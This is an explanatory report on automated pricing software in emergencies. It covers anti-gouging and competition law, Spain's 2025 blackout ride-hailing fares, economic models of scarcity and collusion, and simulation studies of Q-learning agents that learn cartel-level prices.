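# Autonomous pricing agents in emergencies and the limits of legal oversight

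## What pricing agents are and what the law counts as an emergency

A pricing agent is software that chooses and posts prices without a person approving each one. Airlines and hotels have used algorithms to match prices to demand for decades, and online shops, petrol stations and ride-hailing companies now do much the same. The seller decides the software's goals and limits in advance, and the software then uses data to set individual prices, often within minutes.

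Pricing agents keep running when a storm, fire, attack or power failure makes water, fuel or transport scarce. Two bodies of law are relevant to the prices they set then. Anti-gouging laws in many US states and some other countries limit what sellers may charge for essentials during an emergency. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rival sellers from fixing prices together. Both developed to regulate people who decide to raise prices and can later explain why.

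### Five kinds of pricing system

*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 pricing tools from 130 firms. It includes only tools that can change prices themselves, not those that only track rivals or suggest a price. Calzolari and Hanspach relied on suppliers' descriptions and had no access to the code, so their findings about artificial intelligence reflect what vendors advertise. Some of the tools cost only a few dozen euros a month.

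The simplest pricing agent is the repricing rule, a fixed instruction that sets a price from a few inputs, usually rivals' listed prices and the seller's own cost and stock. One tool in the catalogue lets a seller set a price €5 above the cheapest competitor, provided it still covers cost plus €5. The rule does not optimise, so its profitability depends on the person who wrote it. That person can choose which rivals count, set a minimum and a maximum price, and read the rule afterwards to see why it produced a given price. The maximum matters most in an emergency, because a run on goods such as batteries can leave competitors out of stock, and a repricer can then raise the price. Many sellers also rely on the provider's suggested settings. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experimental study of such design features, notes that providers can have a reason to nudge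 clients away from price wars, since profitable clients keep subscribing.

Demand-estimating dynamic pricing replaces the fixed instruction with a forecast. The program uses past sales, current stock or capacity, and rivals' prices to estimate how many units would sell at each possible price, then picks the price that best serves the seller's goal. If the goal is profit, it picks the price *p* that maximizes (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*), where *c* is the cost of a unit and *q*(*p*) is the estimated sales at that price. Some theme parks, according to Lombardelli and Patel (2026) in *This time it's personal*, have replaced separate weekday and weekend tickets with prices that follow the number of tickets already sold. Surge pricing, the automatic raising of fares when demand exceeds supply, is the best-known related system. It "kicks in automatically" when riders outnumber available cars, as Curran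 (2014) explained on Uber's behalf in *An Apology*, after a siege in Sydney. Staff can choose the goal, cap the increase or suspend the system in one district. It is harder to find the reason for a single price than with a fixed rule. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, points out that inspecting a machine-learning model's code explains little about its output, because the output also depends on its training data.

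A Q-learning agent starts without a model of its customers. For each situation it can meet, typically the last prices that it and its rivals charged, it keeps a score for every price on a fixed list. It posts a price, records the profit, and moves that price's score towards the profit plus the discounted value of the next situation. It occasionally posts a random price to find out what that price would earn. Because the goal is long-run profit, economists have often used such programs to study whether software can learn to keep prices high. The seller or programmer chooses the goal, the permitted prices and the amount of experimenting, and can do the early training in a simulated market, where mistakes lose no money. Anyone can print the finished table of scores, but it contains estimated profits without reasons for them. Uber and Lyft use reinforcement learning, the wider family that includes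 Q-learning, to match drivers with riders, but Chen reports little evidence that sellers use complex versions of reinforcement learning to set prices.

Language-model agents are pricing agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They take in text, such as a table of yesterday's sales, a list of rivals' prices, a product description and the seller's instructions. Developers optimise the underlying model to produce likely human language, so the seller states the pricing goal in the instructions and can change it by rewriting a sentence. A person can also put a hard limit in the program that passes the chosen price to the shop. Looking inside the model helps much less because, according to Chen, its outputs can depend on billions of mathematical interactions and methods of explaining them remain unreliable.

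The last kind is the pricing service shared by competitors, also called a common pricing algorithm. Like the other kinds, it may run rules, forecasts or learning models, but several rivals send it data and take prices from it. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords, built its models on the landlords' own data. That data included commercially sensitive figures such as vacancy rates, according to *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The commentary contrasts RealPage with Rainmaker's tool for Las Vegas hotels, which relied on public market data. Rivals' prices can drift together because the service applies one method to all of them or because it pools their information. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) takes this distinction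 from a joint French and German study. Some services optimise for each client separately, while others could pursue the clients' joint profit. Clients may be free to reject a recommendation, but the provider can change the method for all of them, so a single price cap or error may affect much of a market.

People do override pricing programs when they can. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants who could hand their pricing to a program repeatedly overrode it and undercut the prices that such programs set. The experiment used calm laboratory markets, with no sudden shortage.

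### How common automated pricing is

No one has a direct count of the firms that price with artificial intelligence because, as the Kansas City Fed observes, firms do not publicly report it. The broadest recent survey evidence comes from the Bank of England, which asked more than 1,600 British firms about their pricing in the three months to January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel report that 21% used algorithms that respond to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and that firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year. That category includes both rules that match the cheapest rival and machine-learning forecasts.

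Other measures suggest that simple tools are still the most common. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found rule-based pricing everywhere in the Swedish petrol market of 2021 to 2023 and artificial intelligence at only a handful of stations. Three of the four big chains bought their rules from outside providers. In the United States, roles requiring AI skills made up 3% of advertised pricing jobs in 2025, up from 0.12% in 2010, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026). Job advertisements measure hiring, so they miss small shops that rent a pricing tool by the month. For online marketplaces, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) estimates that, on average, about 31% of the sellers for each product keyword use algorithms. It infers use from how closely a seller's prices move with competitors'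 prices, so it may also count sellers who merely face the same costs.

A shop that adopts any of these tools can change prices more often and at less expense. Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy (2026), in *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, conclude from existing research that shocks will pass into prices faster. They judge the evidence inconclusive on whether algorithms raise the general level of prices.

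### Two meanings of emergency

An emergency appears in a pricing agent's data as a sudden change in demand or supply. For example, ride requests double, or half the petrol stations in a town stop reporting stock. The change enters the agent's calculation with the next batch of data, and the agent needs no information about the cause. A surge of ride requests may look the same in the data whether a concert has just ended or a bomb has gone off. A language-model agent could in principle also read a news report or an official notice, but only if the seller supplied it.

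In law, an emergency is a status with a beginning, an end and a map. It begins with a trigger, the event or official declaration that brings an anti-gouging law into force. Before a hurricane, officials can declare an emergency while the storm is still at sea. A blackout or an attack gives no such warning, and the software can then be well ahead of the state. The power failure that hit mainland Spain on 28 April 2025 shows the order of events:

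- **The event.** The grid failed at around 12:30, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Orden INT/399/2025* (2025), the order by which Spain's interior minister later declared the emergency.
- **The automatic rise.** With trains at a standstill, ride-hailing fares climbed. In Barcelona the increase was 300% at Cabify, 116% at Uber and 30% at Bolt, by the radio figures that Dollimore (2025), in *Uber, Cabify and Bolt face probe in Spain after hiking fares*, relays. No published report gives the minute at which the fares began to move.
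- **The public complaint.** A journalist posted that a ride from Madrid to the suburb of Alcorcón cost €90 when €25 was normal, as the local news site Madrid Secreto reported the next day.
- **The official declaration.** Some time before 19:00 the prime minister said that three regions had asked the national government to take charge, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2025), a government press notice. The interior minister declared an emergency in five regions later that day, with effect from the moment of the decision.
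- **The manual override.** Cabify told Madrid Secreto that the high fares had applied for a time, and that it then urgently decided to keep to its standard base price. It gave no hour.

The missing clock times matter because they determine which fares the law covered. Spain had amended its consumer code at the end of 2024, after deadly floods in Valencia, to stop companies with dynamic and personalised prices from raising them when demand jumps in an emergency. The day after the blackout, the Dirección General de Consumo's *Guía para el ejercicio de derechos de consumo tras el apagón eléctrico* (2025) interpreted the ban as applying in regions under a declared national emergency, by then eight of them, until the government ended the emergency. Catalonia was not on the list, although Dollimore's report names it. Under the guide's wording, the ban did not cover the Barcelona fares, or a Madrid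 fare from the early afternoon, before any declaration. A month later the consumer ministry opened an inquiry into the ride-hailing companies. Its announcement, *Consumo abre una investigación a las plataformas VTC* (2025), described the area covered a little more widely, as regions with a formal declaration of either a national or a civil-protection emergency.

Even a quick override of automated pricing can come late. During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber suspended surge pricing at about 22:50, nearly an hour after the attack began, according to Fortune (2017).

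In February 2026 the Spanish cabinet approved a decree-law that would let the government cap prices, with automatic refunds of anything paid above the cap. According to European Consumer Centre Spain's *Spain may limit prices in emergencies to prevent abusive pricing for consumers*, this power, too, depends on a declared emergency. The decree still needed the approval of Congress when Ara published *The Spanish government approves price caps in emergency situations* (2026).

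### Scarcity, collusion and gouging

A €90 fare for a ride that normally costs €25 can have quite different causes. It may be a scarcity price, the price at which demand falls to the quantity available, which sellers can reach without coordinating. Suppose a hardware shop has 40 torches after a blackout and 200 people want one at the usual €10. If only 40 of them would still buy at €30, €30 is the scarcity price.

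A supracompetitive price is higher than the price that independent, competing sellers would reach. Suppose two shops on the same street both charge €12 for torches that cost them €5, when competition would bring the price down to about €6. If both shops are fully stocked and there is no shortage, the €12 price is easy to identify as supracompetitive. In a shortage, the competitive price also rises, so a high price alone is weak evidence of supracompetitive pricing.

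Sellers can hold prices at that higher level by collusion. In the economic sense that Chen uses, rivals collude when they follow a common pricing policy that each keeps to because doing so is profitable and departing from it brings punishment. Merely responding to a competitor's price or to strong demand is not collusion. Tacit collusion involves no communication or agreement. For example, two petrol stations across the road from each other may both stop cutting prices because each has found that the other matches any cut within minutes. Explicit collusion rests on an agreement. The OECD describes a 2016 decision of the UK competition authority on Trod and GBE, two British sellers of posters and frames that agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

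In law, price gouging means charging more for essentials during an emergency than a statute allows. Under a statute that limits increases to 10%, a grocer who raises the price of bottled water from €1 to €3 the day after an emergency is declared has gouged. Charging €3 the day before the declaration may be just as unwelcome, but it does not break that limit.

Anti-gouging law forbids individual sellers from raising the price of covered goods or services too far while an emergency is in force. A typical statute compares the new price with a baseline from before the emergency, and many allow a cost defence, which lets sellers justify an increase by their own higher costs. A seller can break the limit without colluding with anyone, even if the higher price reflects scarcity. Spain's ban is unusual because it targets increases caused by a jump in demand. The consumer ministry puts the possible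 fine at up to €100,000 or six times the unlawful gain.

Competition law forbids coordination among sellers, whether or not there is an emergency, but sets no maximum price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits a "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Because both provisions require some form of agreement or concerted action, they generally leave tacit collusion lawful. A ride-hailing company that triples its fares in a blackout, acting alone, does not violate either provision by doing so.

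## Economic theory: what a profit-seeking agent does when supply runs short

A shop that raises a price in an ordinary week loses some sales, but in a shortage it may lose none because other buyers are waiting for the same stock. Much of economists' debate over emergency pricing follows from this difference, which a simple numerical example of a small market can show.

Suppose six shops in a town sell gas canisters for camping stoves. At a price of P euros, households want Q = 100 − 2P canisters a day. Each shop pays €10 per canister and can supply ten a day, so together they can supply 60.

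If the shops compete, the price settles at €20, where households want exactly 60 canisters. Below €20 the shops run out, so any of them could charge more. Above €20 some canisters go unsold, so their owners have a reason to undercut. If the shops form a cartel instead, they maximise their joint profit, (P − 10) × (100 − 2P), by charging €30. They sell only 40 canisters, but their joint profit rises from €600 to €800 a day.

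Then the power fails, and demand becomes Q = 200 − 2P. Competing shops sell their 60 canisters at the scarcity price of €70. A cartel with plenty of stock would charge €55 and sell 90. With only 60 canisters, it would also charge €70, because at €55 it would turn away people willing to pay more. A pricing agent that set one price for the whole town would find the same price by trial and error. It would earn €3,600 at €70, compared with €3,540 at €69, where it still sells 60 canisters, and €3,538 at €71, where it sells 58.

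An investigator who knows only that canisters cost €70 during the blackout therefore cannot tell whether the shops colluded. Stock levels are better evidence, because a cartel keeps its price up by holding goods back, which a shop with empty shelves is not doing. If the same shops could supply 120 canisters during the emergency, the cartel price would again be higher than the competitive price, and the cartel would have 30 canisters left over.

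| Situation | Competing shops | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand, 60 canisters | €20, 60 sold | €30, 40 sold |
| Emergency demand, 60 canisters | €70, 60 sold | €70, 60 sold |
| Emergency demand, 120 canisters | €40, 120 sold | €55, 90 sold |

### What a 10% cap does

An anti-gouging law that limits increases to 10% above the baseline price of €20 would cap the price at €22. Households would want 156 canisters at that price, but the shops have 60, so queues, speed or luck would decide who gets one.

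If the shops were running a cartel before the power failed, the baseline is €30 and the cap is €33. Households want 134 canisters and still get 60, and each buyer pays €11 more than in the town whose shops competed. A shop that charges €33 complies with the law because the legal maximum now includes the cartel's overcharge.

Little theory supports the specific percentage thresholds in price-gouging laws. Arkansas sets its threshold at 10% and Minnesota at 25%, and *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (Kominers and Dworczak, 2025) finds no clear quantitative reason for either figure. New York's attorney general has also proposed a 10% threshold, above which the state would presume an increase excessive unless the seller needed it to preserve margins, according to Restaurant Dive.

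### The case for letting the price rise

Defenders of surge pricing first point out that at €70 the 60 canisters go to the households that will pay most for them. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, whose 2008 article began the modern debate in business ethics, argued that people pay more for a generator after a disaster because they need it more. Under a price cap, someone with little need for a generator may buy the last one an hour before someone who needs it urgently arrives. A high price also discourages waste. The economist Michael Giberson gives the example of an evacuated family that books two hotel rooms at a capped rate but would have made do with one at a higher price. The second booking leaves fewer rooms for families who arrive late.

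A price cap can also replace a higher price with search costs. *Learning to hoard* (Chakraborti and Roberts, 2021) sets out the standard argument that when the law fixes prices, search costs adjust until the market clears. In the town, a household willing to pay €70 for a canister priced at €22 has reason to spend up to €48 in time and petrol looking for one. If every buyer spends the full €48, shops receive €48 less per canister and buyers are no better off.

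The strongest argument for letting prices rise is that higher prices bring in more supply. Suppose that each euro above €20 draws one more canister into town, so that supply is 60 + (P − 20). The emergency price then settles at about €53 instead of €70, and 93 households get a canister instead of 60. Under a cap of €22, only two extra canisters would arrive. If outsiders bring the new supply, a cartel of the six shops can do no better than €53. If the six shops control it, they maximize profit by selling only 70 canisters at €65 each.

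Ride-hailing is the usual test of this mechanism because drivers can log on within minutes of a fare increase, while canisters and fuel take time to transport.

### The case against: money, time and trust

A household's willingness to pay depends on its money as well as its need. Kominers and Dworczak define price gouging with this in mind. Under their definition, which differs from the legal one, gouging occurs when lowering the price below the market-clearing level would raise total welfare, assuming an extra euro is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

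Their test weighs two effects of a small price cut. The cut moves money from sellers to buyers, which raises welfare if the buyers need it more. It also leaves more people wanting the good than can have it, so some units go to people who value them less. Gouging occurs when

S × (λ_S − λ_B) + E × G < 0

Here S is the quantity sold, and λ_S and λ_B are the average value of an extra euro to sellers and to buyers. E is the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand (the percentage change in each quantity for a 1% change in price), divided by the price. G is the buyers' total gain from buying at the going price.

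In the town where supply is fixed at 60 canisters, each euro off the price costs the shops €60. Buyers pay €60 less but lose about €30 of that gain, because some canisters now go by chance to households that value them less. If all buyers count alike, the cut raises welfare only when a euro is worth more than twice as much to buyers as to the shops' owners. In the town with responsive supply, where the price is €53, a euro must be worth more than four times as much to buyers, because a lower price also reduces the number of canisters.

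The dispute depends largely on how fast supply can respond. During the first hours of a blackout, no price can bring a van from the next region, so a rise from €20 to €70 mostly transfers money from buyers to sellers. A few days later, the same rise may pay for the van. Kominers and Dworczak add that governments and agencies, rather than the market, often organise the additional supply in large disasters, which further weakens the case for high prices. But the case for a cap weakens as supply becomes more flexible. In the long-run equilibrium of a competitive market, where prices are close to costs, gouging as Kominers and Dworczak define it cannot occur.

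Kominers and Dworczak have another reservation about caps. Cutting the price of hand sanitiser from $50 to $40 helps every buyer who could have paid $50 but nobody who cannot pay $40. They would rather transfer money directly to people in need, or combine a rationed, subsidised supply with an open market. They defend anti-gouging laws as "automatic equity stabilizers", a rough temporary substitute that doesn't require anyone to design a programme during an emergency. A cap also needs a plan for the queue, since it is only an assumption that all buyers have the same chance of getting the goods. In practice, queues favour people with free time, information and friends in the right shop.

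### New York's staff report and its critics

These arguments came up in New York in February 2025, when the state's attorney general, Letitia James, proposed new rules for enforcing its price gouging law and issued a staff report with them, *The Economic Case for Price Gouging Laws*. The report's premise is that supply is typically inelastic in the short run, so it hardly grows when prices rise. It also says the laws' critics rely on theory that lacks empirical support.

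The most direct reply is *New York's Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that would repeal price-gouging laws. It accepts that supply responds slowly, and its central objection is that the state should therefore not adopt rules that slow it further, such as a narrow definition of the costs a seller may recover, which could leave out overtime, hazard pay and fast shipping.

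Its leading example is Chazy Hardware, a shop near the Canadian border. When an ice storm cut power to thousands of people in northern New York in January 1998, the shop had one generator. It found 54 more in Burlington, Vermont, on a Saturday and sent a truck over icy roads the next morning. It had already sold 40 of them at its ordinary markup, and put the whole extra cost of the trip on the other 14. The state held that the shop should have spread the cost over all the weekend's sales, and fined it for gouging.

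The case is good evidence that supply can sometimes respond within a day. It is weaker evidence for scarcity prices, because the shop sold most of the generators at its normal margin and raised the price of the rest to cover a cost. A law with a generous cost defence would have allowed everything the shop did.

R Street also cites a simulation by Montgomery, Baron and Weisskopf, in which a proposed federal price-gouging law would have added nearly $3 billion to the harm done by Hurricane Katrina, with the extra losses concentrated in the two worst-hit states. The New York staff objected that the simulation assumed plain price controls, while the state uses subtler restraints. That objection is fair for New York's law, under which cost increases can justify a higher price, but it is a poor defence of a flat percentage cap.

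The field evidence in the reply only partly supports its case. After several hurricanes, Beatty, Lade and Shimshack found that petrol stations' average margins often fell and that most stations held or cut their prices. R Street suggests concern for reputation and fear of prosecution as explanations. Either way, most stations were not using high prices to attract fuel. Research on egg prices during the COVID-19 pandemic is stronger evidence against the laws. Grocers froze their prices while wholesale costs rose sharply, and many cut promotions, limited purchases or left shelves empty. Fear of litigation had made them reluctant to pass on even genuine cost increases.

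### Why people object to a €70 canister

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone in 1984 and 1985. Their best-known question described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair or very unfair.

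The same people accepted many other increases. When a shortage raised the wholesale price of lettuce by 30 cents a head, 79% thought a grocer could add 30 cents to the retail price. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to the price they are used to, and they accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may raise prices to protect that profit, but not to increase it by exploiting a shortage. The cost defence in anti-gouging laws makes the same distinction.

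Concern for the poor does little to explain these answers. Three quarters of respondents accepted a rent increase that covered a landlord's higher costs, even though it would force a tenant on a fixed income to move. Yet 63% objected when a grocer raised the price of a scarce variety of apple by 25% while other apples were plentiful. Respondents seemed to care more about who profits. When a store auctioned its last Cabbage Patch doll before Christmas, 74% disapproved, but only 21% did when the proceeds went to UNICEF. This result fits poorly with the argument from ability to pay, and it suggests that people might object less to a surge fare if the surplus went to a relief fund instead of the platform.

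Respondents also disliked immediate price increases on existing stock, which are normal for software. 79% judged it unfair for a grocer with months of peanut butter in stock to raise the price of those jars as soon as he heard that the wholesale price had risen. A pricing agent that sets prices from current replacement cost reprices its existing stock in the same way every time the supplier's price list changes.

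The surveys used hypothetical cases, and Kahneman and colleagues claimed only to describe opinion. Later work has largely agreed with them. Kominers and Dworczak cite a 2022 survey in which opposition to price surges softened somewhat after people considered the trade-offs, and a 2023 survey of pandemic prices in which people tolerated larger increases than most American gouging laws allowed.

Unpopular price rises can reduce profit. In another question, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised prices while its competitor was temporarily closed. A canister shop that charges €70 on the day of the blackout earns €600 instead of the €100 it would earn at €20. The extra €500 equals five ordinary days' profit, so the shop would have done better to keep the old price if angry customers later cost it a tenth of its ordinary profit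 for more than 50 days. Firms have sometimes reasoned this way even when no law limited their prices. During a petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed fuel and held its prices, and its confidential papers show that its officers worried about seeming unfair.

A pricing agent accounts for this only if the seller includes it in the agent's goal. An agent that maximises today's margin times today's sales charges €70, because the customers who will stay away in March are not in its data.

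### Collusion when demand jumps

The emergency price is the same with or without a cartel, so any effect of collusion must appear before or after the shortage. Repeated-game theory, which studies rivals who compete repeatedly and can punish one another, predicts when collusion will hold.

The best-known result runs against intuition. In Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, sellers collude tacitly and all can see how strong demand is before they set prices. Suppose N sellers share the market equally and each earns Π at the cartel price. One that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and earns about N × Π for a day, so its gain from cheating is (N − 1) × Π. Its loss is K, the future profit that disappears when the others stop cooperating. Cheating pays when

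(N − 1) × Π > K

A boom raises the profit a cartel member can make today by undercutting the others. It doesn't change the future profit the member would lose as punishment, because that depends on average future demand. Members are therefore more tempted to undercut, and the cartel has to lower its price when demand is strongest to stop them.

With unlimited stock, a shop in the canister town gains about €667 by cheating on the cartel on an ordinary day and €3,375 in the emergency. With only ten canisters per shop, cheating gains more on an ordinary day than in the emergency. On an ordinary day, a member of the cartel sells between six and seven canisters at €30, while a cheat can sell all ten and gain about €67. In the emergency, every shop sells out at €70, so a shop that cuts its price attracts no extra customers and gains nothing.

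Rotemberg and Saloner's working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) includes an example of a cartel of five firms whose costs rise with output. As demand grows, the cartel's price first rises, then falls as undercutting it becomes more tempting, and rises again once a price-cutter would no longer want to serve all the customers it attracted. A severe shortage corresponds to that last stage. The theory of price wars in booms therefore applies better to the weeks after an emergency, when deliveries resume while demand is still high and undercutting is profitable again.

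Evidence for the theory is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to the American car industry, where output jumped 45% in 1955. A model of competitive pricing fitted that year, while a collusive model fitted 1954 and 1956. They also found that the real price of cement tended to fall when the economy grew faster. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* tested manufacturing industries and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices in high-margin industries tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions.

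Rotemberg and Saloner assume that everyone sees demand. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, drop that assumption. Their cartel members cannot tell whether a fall in the market price comes from weak demand or from a member secretly selling more. Without punishment everyone would cheat, so they agree to compete for a while whenever the price drops below a certain level, then return to the cartel price. A large enough fall in demand therefore starts a price war even though nobody has cheated.

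Disasters also cause slumps in demand. Suppose an evacuation halves canister sales in the town. A shop that sold nearly seven a day now sells three or four, and cannot tell whether its customers have left or a rival is secretly discounting. Software reduces this doubt where it can read rivals' posted prices every few minutes, but it cannot detect a private discount or count the households that have left. A fall in price after an emergency is therefore also ambiguous. It may come from restored competition, or from members of a cartel cutting prices because they mistook the drop in demand for cheating by another member.

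### Higher prices with no collusion at all

In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), MacKay and Weinstein argue that pricing software creates a third possibility besides the competition and collusion considered so far. Drawing on a model by Zach Brown and MacKay, they describe how algorithms can raise prices while every seller acts alone and in its own interest.

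Suppose two shops sell similar but not identical products, so each keeps some loyal customers. When both reprice weekly, each sets its price taking the other's as given, and competition keeps both prices low. Then one shop gets software that reprices daily. The slower shop now knows that the faster one will undercut on Tuesday whatever price it posts on Monday. A price cut would win it few customers, so it posts a higher price. The faster shop sets its own price a little below that, but still above the old level, and takes a larger share of sales. Both earn more than before. If the slower shop bought the same software, prices would fall back, so it has a reason not to upgrade.

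Two equally fast algorithms can produce the same effect if each sets its price by a rule that responds to the other's. MacKay and Weinstein give a rule of the form p₂ = a + b × p₁, where p₁ is the rival's price. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the shop charges $4 when its rival charges $4, and if the rival cuts to $3, the shop drops to $3.50 almost at once. The rival therefore gains less by cutting than it would if the shop kept its price at $4. With suitable values of a and b, the two shops can end up at the full cartel price. Neither shop gives up profit today for a reward later, and there is no punishment phase for an investigator to find. Rules that lead to competitive prices and rules that lead to cartel prices may have the same form and differ only in the values of a and b.

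Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019, more than 3.5 million observations. Two retailers could reprice at any hour, one once a day, and two only on Sunday mornings. The Sunday retailers charged over 25% more than the fastest for the same products. Brown and MacKay then estimated demand and simulated what prices would have been if all five retailers had the same pricing technology. Compared with that simulation, the differences in speed raised average prices by about 5% and profits by 9.6%. If the effect held across the personal-care products that all five sell, it would cost online shoppers $300 million a year. The 5% estimate depends on how well the simulation represents a market that nobody has observed, and the price gap between fast and slow retailers could partly reflect other differences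 between them.

In an emergency, the finding matters mostly because it affects the baseline for price caps. If software has already raised a price 5% above the competitive level, a cap that allows a further 10% increase permits a price 15.5% above that level. Because the firms have not agreed to anything, MacKay and Weinstein conclude that antitrust law has no remedy. They propose regulating how often firms may change prices, or whether their software may respond to rivals' prices.

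In a sudden shortage, the threat to undercut loses its force, because a shop that is about to sell out has no use for more customers. Differences in repricing speed can still push some shops' prices above the market-clearing level. Suppose three of the six canister shops reprice weekly and still charge €20 when the power fails, while the other three reprice by the minute. The slow shops' 30 canisters go to the first 30 of the 160 households that want one at €20. If those 30 households are a random selection, 130 remain, and the fast shops can sell their 30 canisters at about €81.50. That is higher than the €70 at which the market would have cleared if all six had repriced together, even though the average price in the town is lower.

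## Simulations and laboratory markets with learning algorithms and repricing rules

The pricing rules in Brown and MacKay's model are written to respond to rivals. A Q-learning agent starts with no instructions about rivals, so it could only reach a cartel price by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reported that such agents regularly reached cartel prices in a simulation. Most later research on learning agents and collusion repeats, extends or disputes that simulation.

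### The 2020 simulation

The simulated market has two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs the seller 1. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and each then sees what the other charged. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

which is the share of customers who choose seller 1. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per period, while a cartel would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 each. A cartel member that cut its price to 1.66 could earn about 0.41 for one period and leave its partner with 0.20.

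Each agent chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its table holds a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all, and after each period it updates one of them:

new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The 0.95 is the weight that the agent gives to the next period's profit relative to the current one.

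The agent picks a price at random with a probability that starts at 100% and shrinks steadily. In the main version, about 67% of prices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Training ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. That took between 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the agents experimented. A computer runs these in seconds, but a shop that repriced every five minutes would need about eight years for 850,000 periods, the average at one intermediate level of experimentation.

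Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and cartel profit the agents captured. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the agents captured 70% to 90% of it. In the main version, they captured 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Agents without memory, which cannot react to a rival's price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

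High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since poorly trained agents might not have learned that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one agent to cut its price for one period and let the other follow the strategy it had learned. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other agent cut its price by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The agent that cut first lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation.

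### Does the price war punish anyone?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and saw the same price war after a forced price cut. They also forced one agent to raise its price to the cartel level. Although a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more, the other agent cut its own price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and the old prices then returned as before.

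Their explanation is that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations in the table eventually led back to the pair's usual price or cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions, but they took it as a sign that cooperation was robust. They also pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both agents cut further before recovering, and argued that this would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their usual level. The test with price rises weakens that argument, because prices plunge in the same way after a rise, which needs no punishment.

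Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable plan that each agent could have followed against its partner's fixed strategy. This plan would have earned 17.5% more on average than the agent did. A single-period price cut was not profitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a longer plan was, and the agents never found it. In a smaller check with five pairs of agents that trained until their behaviour was stable, the average gain was still 10.4%. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which repeated the forced-price test, also casts doubt on whether a return to the old price reveals a collusive strategy.

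Customers pay about 1.78 instead of 1.47 whether the agents hold prices up by threats or through habits that two particular agents formed together, but the remedies differ. A regulator could look for threats in the software, while separating the agents should lower a price that depends on their shared habits. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs and switched learning off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive to the cartel level. Calvano and colleagues had earlier paired agents from different runs with learning on, and the profit share dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

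### Exploration, design and training time

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. Once an agent rarely tries random prices, it stops collecting evidence on the alternatives, so it may never retry a price that looked poor early in training.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) point to how the agent uses each period's data. An ordinary Q-learning agent that charges €30 for a gas canister updates only its score for €30. An agent with a model of demand can also calculate what €29 would have earned and update that score too. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the second method brought prices down to the competitive level among agents that maximized only current profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the agents in that study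 explored mechanically, and that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion. The 2026 audit used random exploration and still found large profits that the agents had missed, so the reply does not settle the matter.

The choice of learning method matters at least as much. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in a market for identical goods. One of the seven, UCB, favours prices it has seldom tried, since they may be more profitable than its results so far suggest. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two UCB agents stayed close to the highest price allowed. In the 2020 simulation, Q-learning agents selling identical goods still captured more than 77% of the extra profit a cartel would earn.

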